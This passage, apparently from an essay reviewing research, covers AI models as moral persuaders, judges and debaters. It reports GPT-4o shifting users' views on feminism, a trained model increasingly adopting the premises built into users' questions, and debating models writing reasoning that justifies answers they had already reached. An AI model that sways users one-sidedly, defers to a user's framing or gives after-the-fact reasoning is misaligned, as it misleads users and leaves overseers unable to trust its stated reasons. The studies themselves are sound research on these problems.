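In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk by voice with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some of the 616 participants only recorded their own views, as a comparison group. On an 11-point scale, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model took that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the opposite one. When the researchers gave the model no position, people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

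Someone who thinks that feminism has not gone far enough could see a truth advantage in these results. Frantzi and colleagues discuss several other explanations:

- *Training.* GPT-4o may lean towards one side and therefore argue it better. When users disagreed with it, the model addressed their reasons in 83% of conversations if it was arguing for "not far enough", but in only 24% if it was arguing for "too far".
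- *Social pressure.* Some people may have given the answer they thought was more acceptable.
- *A shortage of arguments.* Coherent, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be harder to find.

A shortage of arguments for a position could be a sign that the opposing position has a structural advantage, if few good arguments for the first exist. But it could also mean that few people have published the good arguments. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. It covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

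The character a model plays can also affect the result. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) assigned ages, nationalities, political views and personalities to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. The models then debated 131 everyday disputes that had divided human raters. Political views and personality most strongly affected the models' first verdicts and the outcomes of the debates. Libertarian characters, for example, reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. An experimenter would therefore have to give both sides the same character.

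### Training a model to argue well

If true moral positions are easier to argue for, training a model to argue well might also improve its moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a similar idea at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that a character in each could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. The model then compared the arguments in pairs, and the researchers trained it to write more like the winners.

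The model's judgments of arguments agreed reasonably well with people's. The researchers showed it 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, each pair in both orders. When it chose the same argument both times, people had also rated that argument higher in 78.5% of cases.

They then tested the model's moral judgment on new material:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options came in the opposite order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
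| Chose the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Accepted the framing of a user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides of the same conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to order, but did not improve its performance on the other moral tests. It became more likely to take for granted an assumption built into a user's question. For example, someone might ask how to make a flatmate apologise when it is not clear that the flatmate did anything wrong. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use whatever premise is most readily available, which is usually the user's.

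Training the model on invented dilemmas instead of ones from novels produced the same pattern, as did also training the private reasoning it writes before answering. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples cut order-dependent verdicts further, to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

The change from 14.3% to 6.6% means that the model more often gives the same answer to the same question. It doesn't show whether the model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other, so it doesn't test consistency reasoning directly. But it illustrates the same difficulty, which is that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

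The correct answers on the fable test are the morals the fables teach, and those morals can be false. A model that recognises them may therefore know more about literature than about ethics. The drop of 3.1 points is probably not due to the choice of fables, but the researchers trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once.

These results also don't show that good arguments lead away from the truth, because the model may have learned to sound confident more than to reason well. During training, its judgments rewarded words such as "must" and "should" more than any other measured feature of style.

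### Verdicts that depend on the format

Experiments with AI judges also need reasonably stable verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask who was in the wrong. Small changes to a story, such as a different location, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the same question did. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. When the researchers asked for a verdict in three different ways, the models gave the same one all three times in only 35.7% of cases.

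This is a problem of stability, like the order effects in people, and it would also make a truth advantage look smaller. Suppose the true side would win 60% of debates in front of a perfectly consistent judge. If 24% of the verdicts flip at random, the true side wins 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.24, or about 55%. Researchers would then need nearly four times as many debates to detect the advantage.

The format of a debate can change which model seems hardest to persuade. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 similar conflicts. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's answers, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of debates, while the other two did so in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 readily adopted the verdict it had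 just read. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. The simultaneous debates alone might therefore suggest that GPT-4.1 had the stronger positions.

Agreement after a debate can also be weak evidence that the arguments were good. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same small model, on questions that included moral ones. They interrupted each copy after it had read the others' messages but before it had written any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B later changed its answer, it was already giving the new answer at the interruption 65.4% of the time. When the model reconsidered without reading other answers, the figure was 22.3%. The reasoning it wrote after reading the others' messages often seems to have justified a change it had already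 made, much as Haidt thinks people's moral reasons justify judgments they have already made.

On questions with known answers, debate among three copies of a model raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with a vote among copies that hadn't talked. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after each reconsidered alone, by 3 to 7 percentage points. In longer debates, three copies provided little more independent evidence than one. A researcher who counted their agreement as three separate wins for a moral position would greatly overestimate the evidence for it.
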